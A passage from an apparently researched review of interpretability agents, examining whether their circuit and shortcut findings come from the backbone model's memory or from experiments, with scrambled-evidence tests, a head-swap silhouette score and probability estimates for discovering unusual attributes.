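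### Answers without experiments

The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4.1, without giving it any tools, what it knew about the "Mary and John" circuit. It named the original paper, described the types of head and listed individual heads by number. Its list of name movers included heads 9.9 and 10.0, which both have that label in the published analysis. The agent's prompt had contained each head's number and example sentences, so the backbone model could have recognised the circuit and answered from memory.

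The agent's work gave no obvious sign that the backbone already knew the published findings. Claude never mentioned recognising the task, most of its explanations did not use the published terms, and both systems made mistakes. One exception was the one-pass system's explanation of head 9.9, which contained the phrase "name mover". An imperfect score and original wording are therefore weak evidence that an agent worked something out for itself.

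The box-tracking circuit showed a different problem. Whenever the researchers asked about it, Claude said it did not recognise the circuit, and it could not list the heads, but it then described how such a circuit would have to work. The circuit would link each object to its box, carry that information forward, identify the box being asked about and copy its object to the end. This broadly matches the published account but omits the finding that some heads pass on the position of the correct object. With only four published descriptions to choose from, GPT-5 might accept an outline like this for many components.

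In searches for shortcuts, guessing is probably a more common problem than recall. When experimenters plant a new shortcut, no paper about it exists for the backbone to recall, but the backbone can still easily guess, for example, that a bird detector relies on beaches.

### Scrambled results

To test whether the systems used their evidence, the researchers corrupted the experimental results for the "Mary and John" circuit in GPT-2 small. They shuffled the numbers in each result and mixed the shuffled version with the original:

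result shown = (1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

The parameter α is the weight on the shuffled numbers in each result, not the share of experiments that were shuffled. At α = 0 the system receives the real result, and at α = 1 it receives only the shuffled one. For both systems, accuracy changed little up to α = 0.7, where every result still contains some of the original signal, and fell sharply above that.

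The sharp fall is good evidence against pure recall, since a system that recited the published answer would not need the results. The flat stretch below 0.7 is harder to interpret. The systems may have used memory to compensate for the noise, or they may have recovered the real pattern despite it.

A rough calculation makes the second explanation plausible. Suppose a name mover head gives 0.8 of its attention to "Mary" in a sentence of 15 words and spreads the rest evenly. With α = 0.7, the shuffled peak is usually larger than the real one in any one sentence, but it lands on a different word each time. Averaged over many sentences, the correct name gets about 0.29 of the attention and every other position about 0.05. At α = 0.9, the averages are 0.14 and 0.06, much harder to tell apart from a few examples. A system that compares several sentences could therefore succeed at 0.7 and fail at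 0.9 without remembering anything.

The fall in accuracy shows that the agent responds to evidence, but not that it learned the answer from evidence. Misleading results may have led the backbone to abandon an answer it would otherwise have remembered. A better test would give the agent evidence that conflicts with its memory, such as results from a suppression head labeled with the number of a name mover head. If the agent then described suppression, it would be following the results.

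### When the published answer is doubtful

Some of the agent's apparent errors may have been corrections to earlier findings. An earlier paper describes head 2.6 in Pythia-160M, the second model that performs the "Mary and John" task, as attending to the previous word. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When the researchers checked 150 samples of general text, the head attended most to the previous word in only 42 percent of cases. It may do so more often in sentences like those in the earlier paper, but the paper's description is at least incomplete.

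The box-tracking circuit has 40 heads labeled "value fetcher", meaning that they find the correct object and copy it to the end. Both systems described some of these heads differently. When the researchers then tested all 40 on 500 examples, only 12 attended most strongly to the correct object more than half the time. For five heads, the logit lens ranked a wrong object first in more than half the examples. A head can fail these tests and still contribute to the right answer, but the heads differ greatly despite sharing a label.

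These disagreements are some of the study's best evidence that experiments influenced the conclusions, because a backbone model that recited or guessed the published account would be expected to agree with it. But the one-pass system also identified the odd value fetchers, so finding them did not require choosing new experiments.

### A score that needs no published answer

The researchers proposed a way to judge the agent's work without relying on earlier papers. Their system explains each head and also groups heads that seem to do the same job. If two heads in a group do the same job, swapping parts of them should hardly change the model's output.

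An attention head has two parts that can be exchanged separately. The KQ part determines which words the head attends to, and the OV part determines what information it passes on. For each pair of heads, the researchers swapped one part at a time and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) to measure how much the model's predictions for the next word changed. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is:

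distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ × (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

They then calculated a silhouette score for each grouping. For a single head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Its silhouette is (b − a) / max(a, b), which is close to 1 when the head fits its group well and negative when it is closer to another group. The averages for the five circuits they tested were:

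| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups | One-pass groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping in every case, but neither was consistently better. The published groups usually had the highest silhouette scores, which suggests that the measure is meaningful. For the Pythia circuit, however, a grouping's silhouette score was almost unrelated to its agreement with the published groups.

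The swap test does not solve the memorisation problem. A backbone model that had memorised the published groups would get the same score as those groups. The test also grades only the grouping, so a correct group with a wrong explanation would pass. The researchers present the test as a proof of concept.

### Do agents favour familiar attributes?

The study of circuits supports a more general worry that agents searching for unknown shortcuts will keep finding familiar ones and miss the unusual ones. The backbone proposes attributes it already associates with model failures, and the agent never tests an attribute the backbone doesn't propose.

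There is good evidence that the backbone's knowledge affects what an agent proposes. Li and colleagues say this probably explains why SAIA did worse on detectors that reverse a stereotype. In the tests on job, loan and university applications, 23 of the 26 reported rows concerned gender, race, ethnicity or religion. But instructions can also narrow a search. Arcuschin and colleagues told their hypothesis generator, OpenAI's o3, to look for broad categories that apply to many inputs and to avoid exact details. These instructions suit a statistical test, which needs an attribute that researchers can vary across hundreds of applications, but they also discourage the generator from suggesting that one odd phrase in a few applications might matter. Some of the familiarity in the results may therefore come from the prompt, which would be easy to change.

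A fixed pipeline, almost by definition, does not test attributes it never proposed. Arcuschin and colleagues call this limit "inherent to any automated hypothesis generation approach". The limit is looser for an agent that revises its ideas, because its test inputs also vary in ways it did not plan, as SAIA's teddy bear pictures did.

Careful testing excludes such accidents. Arcuschin and colleagues discard attributes when editing them often changes something else. But an accidental change might be the only hint of an influence nobody had proposed. One solution is to collect hypotheses from loosely controlled inputs and test them on strictly controlled pairs.

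The conclusion about unusual shortcuts also combines two problems. A shortcut can be unfamiliar to the backbone or rare in the data, and one that is both is the hardest to find. A stock opening phrase in the preferred answers to mathematics questions is unfamiliar but common, and reading more of the data helps find shortcuts like it. The pattern of "always" and "never" that BERT may have used is familiar but rare, and finding shortcuts of that kind requires generating more examples.

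### What a low chance of proposing costs

Suppose that in each round the agent proposes the right attribute with probability q, and that its experiments confirm a correct proposal with probability 0.8. If the rounds are independent, the probability that at least one of n rounds succeeds is:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.8q)^n

Ten rounds succeed 82.5 percent of the time for a familiar attribute with q = 0.2, but 1.6 percent of the time for an unusual attribute with q = 0.002. The experiments are equally good in both cases, so the whole difference comes from the proposals. These values of q are illustrative, since nobody has measured q for real shortcuts.

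Even at q = 0.002, brute force could work, since about 1,000 rounds would give an 80 percent chance of success. At the prices Li and colleagues report for SAIA, those rounds would cost about $300 and take one to two weeks if run one after another. The extra rounds would also produce more false alarms. If 1,000 wrong explanations each had to predict at least 15 of 20 images correctly, about 21 would pass by chance. Testing those 21 on fresh images would leave an average of 0.4 false alarms.

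Brute force fails if the rounds are not independent, and copies of one backbone tend to miss the same hypotheses. If a model has ten shortcuts and the backbone always proposes two of them and never the other eight, the average q is again 0.2, but the agent will find at most two, however many rounds it runs.

The confirmation rate of 0.8 is probably too high for unusual attributes. Li and colleagues warn that SAIA depends on the quality of generated images, which can be a problem for rare concepts. If the agent could confirm an unusual attribute only 20 percent of the time, it would succeed within ten rounds at q = 0.002 only 0.4 percent of the time.

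### Ways to raise that chance

Exemplars can raise q by showing the agent an attribute it would not have thought of. If a fence appears in most of the top-scoring bird pictures, q for "fence" might rise from 0.002 to 0.1, and ten rounds would then succeed 57 percent of the time. The FIND results also suggest a large effect, since on functions that respond to a concept, GPT-4 did much better when the researchers supplied example words.

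Failed predictions help only if the attribute happens to vary in the test pictures. Ten rounds of SAIA's self-evaluation produce 200 pictures. If the image generator adds a fence to 1 percent of them, the agent will see about two fences and could easily dismiss two odd scores as noise. If fences appear in 30 percent of the pictures, each round will contain about six, enough for a pattern to show.

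A list of features taken from the data can include attributes that neither the backbone nor the exemplars suggest, but the order of the list matters. Suppose a sparse autoencoder produces 200 candidate features, one of which is the shortcut, and the agent has time to test ten. If it picks them at random, it has a 5 percent chance of testing the shortcut. If a ranking reliably puts the shortcut among the first 20 and the agent picks its ten at random from those, the chance is 50 percent.

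Experiments can also lead an agent away from a textbook explanation. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) gave an agent questions about which crystal structures a fixed simulation model would favour. The agent had to record every hypothesis, along with its source and estimated probability. For one group of materials, it gave a standard electronic mechanism a probability of 0.50, then lowered this to 0.14 after its tests. The tests also counted against a refined version of the hypothesis. According to the researchers, these failures redirected the search towards a different electronic effect, which became part of the final explanation.

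In the same records, the agent never overturned a hypothesis that it had initially given a probability above 0.7. It may have been confident only when it was right, or it may have tested these hypotheses too weakly. The agent also interpreted the evidence itself, so its final probabilities do not show which explanation is correct.

### Would a stronger backbone help?

One reply to the worry about familiar attributes is that stronger backbones may think of less obvious ones. Most of the main experiments used models that are now well behind the best:

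| Study or system | What it examined | Model that proposed hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| FIND (best agent) | Artificial functions | GPT-4 |
| MAIA | Vision models | GPT-4V |
| SAIA | Vision models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| UNMASK | Text classifiers | GPT-4o |
| Arcuschin and colleagues | Job, loan and university decisions | o3 |
| *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* | Circuits | Claude Opus 4.1 |
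| AuditBench | Language models with planted behaviours | Claude Haiku 4.5 |

Besides lacking ideas, older backbones often failed to work out a rule from their own experiments. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from the same period as the early interpretability agents, including GPT-4o. Each model had to discover a hidden equation by setting the values of variables and observing the result. The variables had names like A and B, so knowledge of the subject could not help. Without examples or guidance, GPT-4o found only 16 percent of the equations and Llama 3.3 70B only 13 percent.

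In the runs the researchers examined closely, only about 22 percent of the unguided exploration steps changed a single variable. Qwen2.5-32B repeated an old hypothesis in up to 44 percent of the runs where it proposed more than one. With guidance, single-variable changes rose to about 92 percent of exploration steps, and the share of equations solved rose to 20 percent for GPT-4o and 25 percent for Llama. Part of that gain may come from an added checker that marked each hypothesis as correct or incorrect for the models. An auditor of an unknown model would not have such a checker.

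Stronger models seem to manage hypotheses better. Takahara and Mizoguchi ran one of their tasks three times each with GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, and found that more capable models made fuller use of the system for proposing, testing and revising ideas. This could raise the chance of finding an unusual shortcut, since an agent that follows up its failures has more opportunities to notice something new. But they did not measure whether the stronger models' ideas were less obvious.

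Evidence from current models is less encouraging. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work, including planning research projects, and judges them by the standards it applies to people. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported an average score of 65 percent for the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the group's standard for employees. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. An interpretability agent with those habits would favour familiar attributes and revise its hypotheses too little. Still, planning a research project differs from guessing what a bird detector relies on, and an agent can test hundreds of guesses with little effort.

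A stronger backbone model may also make the existing tests less informative. Its training data probably covers more known shortcuts, and perhaps the benchmarks themselves, so it could name a planted answer more often without being better at finding a new one.

Researchers could separate these effects by running one agent with several backbones on newly trained models. Before each run, they would ask the backbone to list every shortcut the new model may have learned, without showing it any results. They would then record the source of each later hypothesis, much as Takahara and Mizoguchi did, and count the confirmed shortcuts that were missing from the initial list. If stronger backbones only produced longer initial lists, better prior knowledge would explain their success. If they also confirmed more shortcuts missing from those lists, they would be learning more from the experiments.
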